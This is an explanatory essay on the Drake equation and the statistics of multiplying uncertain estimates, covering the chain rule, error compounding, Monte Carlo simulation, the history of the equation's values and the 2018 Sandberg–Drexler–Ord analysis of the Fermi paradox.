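# The Drake equation and the practice of multiplying uncertain estimates

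## How multiplying estimates works

The Drake equation is a formula for estimating how many civilisations in our Galaxy astronomers on Earth could detect. The radio astronomer Frank Drake wrote it in 1961 as a product of seven factors. Astronomers can measure some factors fairly well, such as the rate at which stars form. For others, such as the share of habitable planets on which life starts, they have only one known case. Physicists before Drake also estimated quantities they couldn't look up by splitting them into parts, guessing each part and multiplying. Later writers applied this method to single future events. In 2021 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated the probability of a catastrophe from artificial intelligence by multiplying the probabilities of six steps.

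The multiplication is simple, but it is easy to use the wrong probabilities or misread the answer. An example with small numbers can show both mistakes.

### The chain rule

The conditional probability of B given A is the probability of B once A has happened. To find it, divide the probability that both happen by the probability of A. Turning that definition round and applying it twice gives the chain rule for three events:

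P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Tsun's *Independence*, a chapter of teaching notes from the University of Washington, calculates the chance that the top three cards in a shuffled pack of 52 are the ace of spades, the ten of clubs and the four of diamonds, in that order. The ace comes first with probability 1/52. Given that, 51 cards remain, so the ten comes next with probability 1/51, and then the four with probability 1/50. The product is 1 in 132,600. A longer sequence adds more factors, each conditional on everything before it. A chain estimate is a probability calculated by multiplying steps in this way. The rule holds whichever event one starts from, so an estimator can pick the order that makes the conditional probabilities easiest to judge.

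A fantasy-game example in Durham University's *Conditional probability and independence* shows why the conditions matter. A player enters a room whose occupant is a goblin with probability 3/8 and otherwise a harmless hobbit. A goblin carries a club with probability 1/4, and a goblin with a club wounds the player with probability 1/2. The player therefore gets hurt with probability 3/8 × 1/4 × 1/2 = 3/64, a little under 5%. Using unconditional probabilities instead would give the wrong answer. Only goblins carry clubs, so the unconditional probability of meeting a club is 3/32, and only armed goblins do any harm, so that of a wound is 3/64. Multiplying 3/8 × 3/32 × 3/64 gives less than 0.2%, about a twenty-eighth of the right answer, because the product counts the rarity of goblins three times.

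Plain probabilities can replace conditional ones when the events are independent, meaning that learning whether some of them happened does not change the probability of the others. For example, three flips of a fair coin all come up heads with probability 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8. Independence between every pair of events is not enough. When two fair coins are tossed, any two of these three events are independent: the first lands heads, the second lands heads, and the two match. But all three happen together with probability 1/4, not the 1/8 that multiplying their plain probabilities gives.

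Events can also be dependent without physically influencing each other. Suppose Tsun has one coin that lands heads 30% of the time and another that lands heads 90% of the time, and someone picks one at random and flips it three times. The chance of heads on the first flip is 60%, and multiplying 60% by itself for three flips gives 21.6%, but the real probability of three heads is 37.8%. A first head is evidence that the person picked the 90% coin, so the chance of a second head rises to 75%, and after two heads the chance of a third is 84%. For six heads in six flips, multiplying gives 4.7%, while the real probability is 26.6%. The flips are dependent because the same unknown fact, which coin was picked, affects the chance of heads on all of them. Many real chains of events share an unknown fact like this.

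Dependence can also make the product too high. A roll of a fair die is at least four with probability 1/2 and at most two with probability 1/3. The product is 1/6, but a single roll cannot be both, so the true probability is 0.

### How errors compound

Even with the right conditional probabilities, the probability of a chain of fairly likely steps falls quickly as steps are added, and slightly raising or lowering every step's probability can change the result a lot.

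| Probability of each of six steps | Probability of all six |
|---|---|
| 60% | 4.7% |
| 70% | 11.8% |
| 80% | 26.2% |
| 90% | 53.1% |

Two people who estimate 60% and 80% at each of six steps end up more than a factor of five apart, even though they might think they roughly agree. With ten steps, their results would be 0.6% and 10.7%, nearly a factor of eighteen apart.

These figures assume that the two people differ in the same direction every time. Errors in different directions partly cancel, which is the usual reason for splitting up a hard estimate. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Art of Approximation in Science and Engineering* (2008) illustrates this with a deliberately crude model in which the exponent of every guess is a third too high or a third too low. If the true value is 10^12, a single guess is either 10^8 or 10^16, which is off by a factor of 10,000. If the person instead splits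 the quantity into sixteen equal factors of about 5.6, the guess for each factor is either 3.2 or 10, with equal chances. Four random runs of this gave products between 10^10.5 and 10^13, the worst of which was off by a factor of about 30.

The notes give a similar example from practice, an estimate of annual American oil imports. Asked for the figure directly, the writer would have given a range from a million to a trillion barrels. After breaking the question into parts, he would have been surprised to be wrong by more than a factor of ten, and his estimate was off by about 10%.

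In the model, splitting the estimate helps only because errors cancel. If the guesser goes low on all sixteen factors, the product is 10^8, the same as the low guess made in one go. The combined error grows roughly with the square root of the number of factors when the errors are independent, but with the number itself when they share a direction. Splitting a question into parts therefore protects well against scattered mistakes but not against consistent optimism or pessimism.

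### Ranges in place of single numbers

So far each factor has had a point estimate, a single number with no statement of how uncertain it is. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, object that anyone who multiplies point estimates implicitly claims complete certainty about every factor, though people are seldom that certain. The alternative is to give each factor a distribution, which is a spread of possible values, each with a weight.

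The shape of a factor's distribution can matter as much as its range. If a factor might lie anywhere from 0.001 to 1, a uniform distribution gives equal weight to equal stretches of that range, so about 90% of the weight falls above 0.1 and the median is about 0.5. A log-uniform distribution gives equal weight to each order of magnitude, so one third of the weight falls between 0.001 and 0.01, one third between 0.01 and 0.1, and one third between 0.1 and 1. This puts the median near 0.03. The log-uniform distribution is usually a better match for the beliefs of someone who doesn't know even the rough size of a factor.

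Multiplying distributions by formula is often hard, so people commonly use Monte Carlo simulation, which replaces algebra with repeated random trials. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam thought of it in 1946 while playing solitaire during an illness. After spending a lot of time trying to calculate the chance of winning a game, he wondered whether it would be more practical to lay out the cards a hundred times and count the wins (quoted in Eckhardt, 1987, *The Monte Carlo Method*). A pack has around 8 × 10^67 possible orders (Summerscales, 2023, *Hitting the Jackpot*). Ulam's colleagues at Los Alamos used the method to follow neutrons through the materials of a hydrogen bomb, running the first calculations on an electronic computer in 1948. One of them, Nick Metropolis, named the method after the casino town.

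A die is enough to run a small simulation by hand. Suppose a chain has three independent factors, and each could equally well be 0.1, 0.3 or 0.9. Roll once per factor, reading a one or two as 0.1, a three or four as 0.3, and a five or six as 0.9. Rolls of four, one and six give 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.027. Rolls of five, five and three give 0.243. Write down each product and carry on for a few thousand rounds, and the list settles into this pattern:

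| Product | Share of rounds |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 in 27 |
| 0.003 | 3 in 27 |
| 0.009 | 6 in 27 |
| 0.027 | 7 in 27 |
| 0.081 | 6 in 27 |
| 0.243 | 3 in 27 |
| 0.729 | 1 in 27 |

Each row is three times the one above, and on this logarithmic scale the shares form a symmetrical hump. On an ordinary scale, the same products bunch up near zero with a long tail to the right. This pattern is typical because multiplying numbers amounts to adding their logarithms, and sums of many independent quantities tend towards a bell curve. Products of many independent factors therefore tend towards a log-normal distribution, which is a bell curve in the logarithm.

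The method is standard well outside astronomy. JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), an international guide for measurement laboratories, sets it out for any number of uncertain inputs and one output. The sampling error falls with the square root of the number of trials, so 10,000 trials are ten times as precise as 100. More trials do not improve the input distributions. The United States Environmental Protection Agency accepts the method in risk assessment, but its *Guiding Principles for Monte Carlo Analysis* requires "adequate supporting data and credible assumptions", and adequate data are hard to get for an event that nobody has ever observed.

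### Mean, median and geometric mean

A simulation produces a long list of numbers, and a panel of experts produces a shorter one. Either list can be summarised by its mean, median or geometric mean. The mean is the sum of the values divided by how many there are. The median is the middle value when they are sorted. The geometric mean is the nth root of the product of all n values, which is equivalent to averaging their orders of magnitude.

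On a tight set of values the choice makes little difference. *The statistical basis of Fermi estimates* has five guesses at a population whose true size is around 18 million: 10, 20, 20, 30 and 35 million. Their mean is 23 million, their median 20 million and their geometric mean about 21 million. A skewed set is another matter. Here are five estimates of some quantity, and then the same five with the lowest one cut by five orders of magnitude:

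| Estimates | Mean | Median | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1; 10; 10; 100; 10,000 | 2,024 | 10 | 40 |
| 0.00001; 10; 10; 100; 10,000 | 2,024 | 10 | 4 |

The largest value determines almost all of the mean, so the change at the bottom barely affects it. Neither extreme affects the median. The geometric mean drops by a factor of ten because one person out of five became much more pessimistic. None of the three is the correct average in general. If the five values are equally likely to be true, the mean gives the expected value, and the median better describes a typical outcome. Mistaking one for the other can seriously mislead a reader because the two can be very far apart. In the main simulation that Sandberg and colleagues ran, the mean number of civilisations in the Galaxy was 27 million and the median was 0.32.

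People who combine probabilities often apply the geometric mean to odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. A probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.25. If three forecasters give an event probabilities of 50%, 20% and 0.1%, the ordinary mean is 23%, and the geometric mean of the odds, converted back into a probability, is 5.9%. If the third forecaster lowers the estimate from 0.1% to one in a million, the ordinary mean is still 23%, but the probability from the geometric mean falls to 0.6%.

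### Counts and single events

A product of estimates may be a count or a probability, and the two are easy to confuse because the arithmetic looks the same. In a town of 1,000 houses, each with a 1 in 500 chance of catching fire this year, the expected number of fires is 1,000 × 1/500 = 2. This is an average over many such years, and it can be any size. If the houses catch fire independently, about 13.5% of such years would still have no fires. The chance that one particular house burns to the ground is the chance that a fire starts, times the chance that it spreads given that it started, times the chance that the fire brigade comes too late given both. This product is a probability, so it cannot exceed 1, and it includes no large count to offset the small factors.

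The Drake equation estimates N, the expected number of detectable civilisations in the Galaxy. Sandberg and colleagues sum up this type of reasoning as "sites × probability". For a given N, the chance that there are no such civilisations is close to e^−N, so even an N of 1 leaves about a 37% chance of none. Carlsmith's six steps, by contrast, concern one event on one planet, and their product is a probability.

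The huge number of sites also gives rise to the Fermi paradox, the apparent conflict between a high expected number of civilisations and the absence of any sign of them. It is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked his colleagues at Los Alamos in 1950 where everybody was, meaning beings from other worlds. The Galaxy has at least 100 billion stars. If one star in a million gave rise to a civilisation, there would have been 100,000 of them, and on modest assumptions about their ability to travel, send signals or alter their surroundings, people on Earth should have seen some trace by now. Many proposed explanations say that other civilisations are hiding, or that they destroy themselves before they reach the stars, but Sandberg and colleagues point out that any such mechanism would have to be extremely reliable. For example, one that removed 99% of those 100,000 civilisations would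 still leave a thousand.

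## Drake's equation and the values put into it, 1961 to 2017

In April 1960 Frank Drake began using a radio telescope at Green Bank, West Virginia, to listen for artificial signals from two nearby Sun-like stars. The search, Project Ozma, ended in July without finding any. It interested J. Peter Pearman, a staff officer at the US National Academy of Sciences who wanted the government to support the search for life elsewhere, and he telephoned Drake to propose a meeting. According to Drake (2010), in *The Origin of the Drake Equation*, the two tried to name every scientist they knew who was even thinking about the subject and came up with ten, including themselves.

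The subject had only recently become respectable. The historian Steven Dick explains in *The Drake Equation in context* (2015) that astronomers had for several decades favoured a theory in which planets form through rare collisions, but by the 1950s had returned to the view that planets are a common by-product of star formation. Chemists had also produced complex organic molecules under conditions imitating the early Earth. Even so, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg (1961) warned Pearman in a letter that "very little will be settled" by the meeting, though he thought it should prompt people to take a new look at the questions.

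### The seven factors

Drake wrote the agenda because there was nobody else to do it. He listed what someone would need to know to discover life in space, and then tried to put the topics in order of importance. They all seemed equally important. Then he noticed that multiplying them together would give the number of civilisations that astronomers could detect. When the meeting opened on 1 November 1961, he wrote the result on a blackboard:

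N = R × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

The first six factors give the number of detectable civilisations that arise in the Galaxy each year. Multiplying by L, the number of years they remain detectable, gives the number that exist at any one time. The table shows the values that later accounts usually attribute to the meeting, beside those of one participant, the astronomer Carl Sagan. Sagan published the formula in *Direct Contact Among Galactic Civilizations by Relativistic Interstellar Spaceflight* (1963), two years before Drake's own paper on it.

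| Factor | Meaning | Green Bank, 1961 | Sagan, 1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | Suitable stars that form each year | 1 | 10 |
| fp | Fraction of those stars with planets | 0.2 to 0.5 | 1 |
| ne | Planets suitable for life, per star with planets | 1 to 5 | 1 |
| fl | Fraction of those planets on which life starts | 1 | 1 |
| fi | Fraction of planets with life on which intelligence evolves | 1 | 0.1 |
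| fc | Fraction of planets with intelligent life that produce a detectable civilisation | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.1 |
| L | Years for which such a civilisation remains detectable | 1,000 to 100 million | 10 million |
| N | Detectable civilisations in the Galaxy now | 20 to 50 million | 1 million |

The Green Bank conference produced no official estimates, as Cosmos' *Science history* points out, and accounts of the individual values in the table's Green Bank column differ. Drake remembered that the participants' best guesses for the first six factors multiplied to roughly 1, which made N about equal to L. The ranges in the table multiply to only 0.02 to 0.5. With Sagan's figure of ten new stars a year, they would give 0.2 to 5, which fits Drake's memory better. Drake also recalled that the observatory's director, Otto Struve, ended the meeting with a toast to L, hoping it would turn out to be enormous.

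Drake described his topics as "utterly independent", but the fractions are conditional, as in the chain rule of probability, because fi applies only to planets that already have life, and fc only to planets that already have intelligent life. Sagan also saw that some factors might depend on N. Travellers could carry life between planets, deliberately or by accident, which would raise fl in a crowded Galaxy. Civilisations with many neighbours might keep communicating for longer, or learn from them how to avoid destroying themselves, which would raise L. N would then appear on both sides of the equation, and multiplying seven separately chosen numbers would not give its value.

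### One set multiplied through

Sagan argued for each of his values. For R, he divided the roughly 10^11 stars in the Galaxy by its age of roughly 10^10 years, which gives ten new stars a year. He knew that the present rate was at least ten times lower and that the early rate might have been far higher, but he wanted the average over the Galaxy's life.

Sagan based his value for fp on how fast stars spin. All but the hottest stars rotate slowly, and astronomers generally thought that these stars had passed their spin to a surrounding cloud of gas. Such a cloud should then condense into planets. Since more than 98% of stars belong to the slowly rotating types, he set fp at 1. For ne, he counted two favourable planets in the Solar System, Earth and Mars, and halved the number to 1 because about half of all stars have companions that might make planetary orbits too erratic for life.

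The biological factors had much less evidence behind them. Sagan set fl at 1 because life seemed to have started quickly on Earth and because laboratory work suggested that self-copying molecules were bound to form. He also thought that life had probably started at least twice in the Solar System, but nobody has yet found a second case. For fi, he argued that natural selection would probably favour intelligence wherever it was genetically possible, and pointed to the large brains of whales and dolphins. He chose 0.1 because only one group of animals on Earth had combined intelligence with the ability to handle objects, and only recently. He also chose 0.1 for fc, for much the same reasons.

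The first six values multiply to 10 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1, or one new civilisation every ten years.

Sagan had no example from which to estimate L, because Earth had been capable of interstellar radio for only a few years. He considered two extremes, with N below 10 if civilisations destroy themselves within a century and above 10 million if they survive that period and last more than 100 million years. He thought it reasonable that at least a few per cent survive, took 10 million years as the average lifetime for all civilisations, and arrived at N = 1 million.

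Hardly any of the civilisations in Sagan's account have a lifetime close to that average, since most die out early and a few last for an immense time. Drake used to show the same effect in lectures by asking everyone in the audience to write down a value for L. In his example, 90 people out of 100 write 100 years, nine write 2,000 years and one writes a billion. The median is 100 years, but the mean is about ten million, almost entirely because of the one answer of a billion.

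Drake found this encouraging because a few very long-lived civilisations would make N large. But the slips of paper were a sample of opinions about L, not of the lifetimes of actual civilisations. Suppose one new civilisation arises each year. If one in a hundred actually lasts a billion years, the Galaxy contains about ten million. If instead there is a 1% chance that civilisations typically last a billion years, and a 90% chance that they last a century, the most likely number is about 100. The expected number is about ten million in both cases, but only the first justifies confidence that the Galaxy contains many civilisations.

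### From agenda to estimate

Drake told his daughter, the journalist Nadia Drake, in an interview published as *The Drake Equation Turns 50*, that he wanted to understand what governs the number of civilisations and "to see if I could quantify that number". The equation then became the meeting's agenda, and the participants put numbers into it at once. Popular accounts, by contrast, often describe it as a discussion aid that later writers mistook for a calculation.

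N mattered to them in practice because it determines how far away the nearest civilisation is likely to be. Sagan estimated that if there were a million civilisations, the nearest would be several hundred light years away, so a question and its answer could take up to 1,600 years. He reported that the participants' estimates of the distance to the nearest civilisation ranged from ten to several thousand light years. A signal weakens with the square of distance, so detecting one from the far end of that range would require a telescope tens of thousands of times more sensitive than detecting the same signal from the near end.

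Sagan then reasoned from his N that if each of a million civilisations launches one starship a year, an average star receives a visit every 100,000 years, and a planet with intelligent life more often. He concluded that a visit to Earth within historical times was statistically likely, and suggested that ancient legends might be worth studying for evidence of one. He called the factors "poorly known" and invited readers to be sceptical, but his conclusion about human history depended on several guesses about biology and one about the survival of civilisations.

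Other writers used the reasoning to support larger searches. Bernard Oliver, an engineer who had attended the Green Bank meeting, led Project Cyclops, a 1971 NASA design study for a search system. The study also put the product of the first six factors at about 1. In *The Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, Oliver described a "quiet revolution" in which scientists had come to accept that the universe may be full of intelligent life. An article in *Scientific American* argued that processes like those that produced life on Earth must be fairly common and that the technology for making contact already existed. Its discussion of numbers began with an acknowledgment of "our present ignorance".

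A cheap search for something very important can be reasonable even if N is small and success is unlikely. But a large N made it much easier to make the case to a funding body, and it also gave some idea of how long the search would take.

By 2018 researchers had published dozens of calculations of N, in which Sandberg and colleagues found values from 0.0003 to 100 million. Nearly two thirds were above 100. Most of the spread comes from the guesses put into the equation, but some comes from differences in what people were counting. Sagan, for instance, counted only civilisations that were well ahead of Earth's in technology and interested in communicating, while Drake wanted to count any that astronomers could detect.

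Sandberg and colleagues describe two schools. Members of the "N ≈ L" school follow the Green Bank participants in thinking that about one civilisation arises each year, so that everything depends on how long civilisations last. Members of the "N ≈ 1" school think that at least one of the earlier factors is very small and that humanity is probably alone or nearly so. Values that people have seriously proposed can support either position:

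| | R | fp × ne × fl | fi | fc | L | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High set | 3 | 0.026 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 billion | 15.6 million |
| Low set | 1.5 | 0.00001 | 0.000000001 | 0.2 | 304 | about 10^−12 |

The two answers differ by about nineteen orders of magnitude, although the star formation rates in the two sets of values differ only by a factor of two.

A single example, the history of life on Earth, does little to restrict guesses at fi. From that same evidence, the Green Bank participants chose 1 and Sagan chose 0.1. Pascal Lee of the SETI Institute, a research organisation in California, chose about 0.0002 by dividing the million or so years since early humans appeared by the 4.6 billion years since the Earth formed. The biologist Ernst Mayr stressed that only one species among billions had become intelligent, which is the source of the one in a billion in the low set. Drake replied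 that some species has to be first, and that it will find itself alone. Mayr's figure is also a fraction of species, whereas fi is a fraction of planets, and a planet needs only one intelligent species to qualify. The rarity of intelligence among species may still be a reason to expect a low fi, but the value of fi can't be calculated from it.

Some writers looked for data on L instead. In *Are We Alone in the Cosmos?*, Michael Shermer contrasts published values of N, such as Thomas McDonough's 4,000 and Sagan's one million, and argues that history offers plenty of evidence about how long civilisations last. He compiled the lengths of 60 civilisations, from Sumeria onwards, and got an average of about 420 years. But none of the 60 could send a signal to another star, and Rome's successors kept much of its technology, which suggests that a society's ability to transmit could outlast its government.

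### Why the product looked rigorous

The formula itself is hard to dispute. Drake compared it to counting the students at a university, according to an article from the SETI League. If 5,000 students enter each year and stay for an average of four years, the university has 20,000 students. The same calculation works for anything that arrives at a steady rate and stays for a while. The number of detectable civilisations is therefore the rate at which they appear times the average time they last, and the first six factors split that rate into parts.

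The formula is not quite true by definition, because the Galaxy has not been steady. The Sun was already more than four billion years old when humans built radio telescopes, so the number of civilisations today depends on how fast stars formed billions of years ago. The equation also leaves out civilisations that spread from one star to another. Both omissions matter, but each accounts for at most a small part of the nineteen orders of magnitude above. Even a correct formula is useful only to someone who has values to put into it, as a university administrator has for the intake and the length of a degree.

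This is easy to overlook because the measured factors and the guesses look alike on the page. Sagan supports his value for fp with stellar rotation and the physics of gas clouds, citing the astronomical literature throughout, but bases fc on a remark that Earth is probably not very unusual. Sandberg and colleagues note that such calculations often combine carefully estimated astronomical quantities with ad hoc guesses. Measuring R to three decimal places would not help if fl might be 1 or one in a trillion. The answer is also a single number, so a reader who sees only "one million civilisations" cannot tell which factors have been measured.

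Drake thought the equation was the opposite of speculative, as some people had called it, because everything it assumes has already happened at least once. That shows that none of the fractions is zero, but not whether they are closer to one in ten or one in a trillion, because people could only ask the question from a planet where every step had succeeded.

For *The nonsense math effect*, the mathematician Kimmo Eriksson (2012) recruited 200 American adults with postgraduate degrees through an online labour market. He paid them 50 cents each to read two abstracts from published papers and rate the quality of each piece of research from 0 to 100. One abstract was about food sharing among islanders in the Torres Strait, and the other was about how a criminal record affects job seekers. For each participant, Eriksson added a sentence to one of the two abstracts, chosen at random. The sentence,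 which made no sense in either abstract, announced a mathematical model of "sequential effects" and gave an equation he had adapted from an unrelated paper on reaction times.

| Field of degree | Participants | Average advantage of the abstract with the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |
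| All | 200 | 4.7 |

The overall advantage was statistically significant but small compared with the variation between individuals, whose differences had a standard deviation of 21 points. Among people with degrees in mathematics, science or technology, Eriksson found no advantage. He cautioned that he had not tested whether mathematical training was the reason, and that people may be impressed by whatever they don't understand. No participant saw an abstract with an irrelevant non-mathematical sentence, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the equation from that of a longer or more technical-sounding abstract.

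At most, Eriksson's result makes it plausible that some readers outside the sciences gave the Drake equation more credit because it was an equation. It is not evidence that the equation fooled people, since every symbol in Drake's formula has a meaning and the formula follows from simple arithmetic. The people who first discussed it were mostly scientists and engineers, the group in which Eriksson found no effect. He also measured opinions about the quality of research, not whether readers believe a number that comes out of an equation.

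### Critics and defenders

Dick, quoted by Sandberg and colleagues, complained that perhaps no other equation in the history of science had given answers eight orders of magnitude apart, and that each scientist seemed to bring "his own prejudices and assumptions" to it. This fairly describes how people used the equation, but a wide range is not a defect in itself. If nobody knows how often life starts, the range of answers should be wide, and Sandberg and colleagues think eight orders of magnitude is too narrow.

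The novelist Michael Crichton went much further in *Aliens Cause Global Warming*, a lecture at the California Institute of Technology (Crichton, 2003). He said that none of the factors can be known and most cannot even be estimated, so anyone who uses the equation has to fill it with guesses, which are "merely expressions of prejudice". He called the equation meaningless because its result can be anything from zero to billions, added that nobody can test it, and concluded that SETI is a religion. He used the lecture mainly to attack climate science and earlier research into nuclear winter, and presented the acceptance of Drake's equation as the point at which scientific standards began to slip.

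Crichton wrongly dated the meeting to 1960, and the formula he showed was a later variant by Sagan that starts from the number of stars instead of the rate at which they form. More seriously, astronomers already had a fair estimate of star formation in 1961, and by 2003 they were finding planets around other stars. His criticism of the social factors was stronger. Nobody has any data on what fraction of intelligent species build transmitters, so calling a number for it an "informed guess" suggests information that does not exist.

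Crichton's conclusion about SETI does not follow, however. An equation with unknown inputs still has meaning, because it specifies exactly what someone would have to find out. And a search for signals does not depend on the equation. Gertz (2021), in *The Drake Equation at 60*, agrees with Crichton that the equation cannot be used to find N, and abandons or redefines each of its factors. But he draws the opposite conclusion about searching, which he considers the only way anyone might eventually determine N.

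In the best-known defence of the equation, the astronomer Jill Tarter called it "a wonderful way to organize our ignorance". This modest claim is a good one, because the equation separates a question about planets, which astronomers could answer with better telescopes, from questions about chemistry and evolution that need other kinds of evidence. Vakoch and Dowd used the equation this way to organize their history *The Drake Equation* (2015), which gives each factor one chapter on thinking before 1961 and another on what came after.

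A tribute to Drake in *Scientific American* makes the stronger claim that he "quantified our ignorance, and in doing so put bounds on it". This is only half right, because the equation can give an upper limit for N but not a lower one. The fractions fl, fi and fc cannot exceed 1, so setting them to 1 gives the upper limit once the other factors have values. The two schools disagree about how low the fractions might be, which the equation does not limit.

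### What astronomers have measured since

When Drake wrote the equation, the rate of star formation was the only factor that astronomers knew at all well. Calculations from 2010 put it at 0.68 to 1.45 solar masses per year. The average new star has about half the Sun's mass, so this is about one to three stars a year. Sandberg and colleagues allow a wider range of 2 to 16 solar masses, which still spans less than one order of magnitude.

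The greatest progress has been on planets. In 1961 the Solar System was the only known planetary system, but astronomers now know of thousands of others. They detect some planets by the slight back-and-forth pull on the star, and others by the dimming of the star's light when a planet passes in front of it. A 2012 analysis used the brief brightening of a distant star when a nearer star's gravity bends its light. Planets around the nearer star add their own small signal to this brightening. The analysis indicated that stars have planets as a rule, with an average of at least one per star. This puts fp close to 1, as Sagan had guessed.

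The main evidence for ne comes from NASA's Kepler space telescope, which recorded the dimming of stars as planets passed in front of them. In 2013 astronomers estimated from its data that the Galaxy could have as many as 40 billion roughly Earth-sized planets in habitable zones, the range of distances from a star at which a planet's surface could have liquid water. About 11 billion of these would orbit stars like the Sun, and the rest red dwarfs, which are smaller and cooler. With 100 billion stars in the Galaxy, fp × ne is then about 0.4. *On 300 Million Habitable Zone Planets* (Centauri Dreams, 2020) discusses a lower estimate, which would make it 0.003. These estimates depend heavily on which stars and planets astronomers count.

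With the new values of two stars formed a year and 0.4 for fp × ne, Sagan's guesses for the other factors give 80,000 civilisations instead of a million. With the lower count of planets, they give 600. A different guess about the origin of life could easily change N by far more than these new values do.

The measurements of ne also cover less than Drake had in mind. He wanted the number of planets hospitable to life, but Kepler could show only a planet's size and its distance from its star. Mars, at the edge of the Sun's habitable zone, has no known life, while Jupiter's moon Europa, far outside the zone, has an ocean under its ice. Some scientists argue that complex life also needs a large moon, moving continental plates or a giant planet that deflects asteroids. Sandberg and colleagues note that estimates of ne range from less than one in a trillion, when people include such conditions,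 to more than 1, when they count icy moons. They count any rocky planet in a habitable zone and leave other requirements to later factors. Astronomers have measured ne partly by defining it more narrowly, which has moved some of the original uncertainty into fl.

The last four factors remain guesses. Chemists have found many ways to make the building blocks of life, and Drake thought this strongly suggested that life is common, but nobody has seen life start. Fossils suggest that it appeared early on Earth, which might mean that it starts easily, but all known organisms share a common origin, so there is no sign that it started here twice. Published values run from 0.01 to 1 for fc and from 50 years to billions of years for L. Drake thought that nobody could plausibly estimate L before finding other civilisations.

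In 2016 the astronomers Adam Frank and Woodruff Sullivan used the new measurements without guessing the remaining factors. They dropped L and calculated how low the probability of a technological species arising on a given habitable-zone planet would have to be for Earth's to be the only one in the Galaxy's history. The threshold was about one in 60 billion. For the observable universe, it was about 2.5 × 10^−24. These thresholds depend mostly on counts of stars and planets, so they are much firmer than any value of N, but they don't establish whether the true probability is higher or lower. A probability of one in 60 billion is not extreme for a process that might require several rare chemical accidents in a row.

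### Early attempts to use distributions

Before 2018, a few researchers replaced the point estimates with probability distributions. In papers from 2010 onwards, Claudio Maccone gave each factor a range, treated every value in it as equally likely, and combined the seven into a distribution for N. This was an advance on using single numbers, but if fl is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the chance that it is below one in a million is itself one in a million. Anyone who uses that distribution has therefore almost ruled out a very rare origin of life before calculating anything.

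Nicolas Glade and colleagues (2012) treated the appearance of civilisations as a random process, so that their number varies around an average. This variation is different from uncertainty about the average itself. If civilisations arise independently and the expected number is 10,000, the actual number will usually be within a few hundred of that, and the chance of none at all is e^−10,000, which is effectively zero. Uncertainty about whether civilisations are common could make an empty Galaxy quite likely, but a model with a fixed average does not include that uncertainty.

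Duncan Forgan (2009) used Monte Carlo simulation to build artificial galaxies and test hypotheses about how life develops. Simulations based on a model of the Galaxy's stars and planets have given numbers of civilisations that differ by a factor of about 100. Lares, Funes and Gramajo (2020) point out in *Monte Carlo estimation of the probability of causal contacts between communicating civilisations* that such simulations still need values for unknown or uncertain quantities. Running a simulation thousands of times shows what would happen if a hypothesis were true, but not how plausible the hypothesis is.

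Nikos Prantzos (2013) connected the equation with the Fermi paradox and used the absence of visitors to limit the values of its factors. According to Sandberg and colleagues, the other three aimed mainly to make the equation more precise and did not apply their results directly to the paradox. Anyone who starts with a large N and adds only a modest spread still expects many civilizations in the Galaxy and has to explain why astronomers have found none.

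## The 2018 analysis: distributions in place of single guesses

Sandberg and colleagues, three researchers at the University of Oxford, gave each factor in Drake's equation a distribution wide enough to cover what scientists do not know about it, then applied the result to the Fermi paradox. They concluded that an empty Galaxy should hardly surprise anyone. Their average for N is as high as many earlier estimates, but more than half of the probability lies below 1. The work contains no new measurements. In a Q&A about it, they accept the label "armchair astrobiology" and explain that their real subject is how to handle uncertain quantities when multiplying them.

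### Nine uncertain factors

In the paper's toy example, the probability that a civilisation arises at a particular star is the product of nine factors. If each factor is 0.1, the product is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars then has 100 civilisations on average, and if they arise independently, the chance that it has none is e^−100, or 3.7 × 10^−44. Anyone who trusted those numbers would find an empty sky very hard to explain.

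Now suppose that nobody knows the factors exactly, and that each could equally well be anything from 0 to 0.2. The average of each factor is still 0.1, and the average number of civilisations is still 100, because the mean of a product of independent quantities is the product of their means. Sandberg and colleagues ran a Monte Carlo simulation of this version and found a 21.45% chance of an empty galaxy.

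Several fairly low factors in the same round are enough to make the product tiny, even though none of the nine ranges is extreme and a factor falls below 0.02 only one time in ten. The expected number of civilisations is below 1 in about a quarter of the rounds and below 9 in half of them. The average is 100 only because in a few rounds nearly every factor is close to 0.2, which gives thousands of civilisations.

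### One rate shared by every star

Let q be the probability that a given star produces a civilisation, and M the number of stars. If someone knew q, the chance that all M stars are empty would be (1 − q)^M, which is very close to e^(−Mq) when q is small. Since nobody knows q, the chance of an empty galaxy is the average of e^(−Mq) over all the values q might have. Someone who uses point estimates averages q first and puts the result into the formula, which gives a different quantity, e^(−M × average q).

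Jensen's inequality, named after the Danish mathematician who proved it in 1906, determines which of the two is larger. On a curve that bends upwards, the average height of several points is never less than the height of the curve at their average position. The curve e^(−x) bends upwards, because it drops steeply at first and then flattens out. Therefore:

average of e^(−Mq) ≥ e^(−M × average q)

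The two sides are equal only if q is known exactly. Suppose q is equally likely to be 0 or two in a billion. The average of q is then one in a billion, so with 100 billion stars the right-hand side is again 3.7 × 10^−44. The left-hand side is the average of 1 and e^−200, which is about 50%.

The blogger Scott Alexander makes the same point in *SSC Journal Club* by imagining that God flips a coin and creates 10 billion alien civilisations if it lands heads and none if it lands tails. The expected number is 5 billion, but nobody who knew about the coin would be puzzled to find none, because they would conclude that it had landed tails.

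Jensen's inequality gives only the direction of the error. The size of the error depends on the probability that q is below about 1/M, the level at which a galaxy of M stars would have one civilisation on average. In the toy case that probability is about a quarter, so the error is very large. If the factors ranged only from 0.09 to 0.11, even the lowest possible product would give 39 civilisations on average, and the chance of an empty galaxy would remain negligible.

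The argument also depends on all the stars sharing the same unknown rate. If each star instead had its own nine factors, drawn separately from 0 to 0.2, some stars would be much more favourable than others. But the differences would average out over 100 billion stars, and the chance of an empty galaxy would go back to 3.7 × 10^−44. Our ignorance about chemistry and evolution mostly applies to all stars alike. If life needs an extremely improbable molecule to get started, it needs one everywhere.

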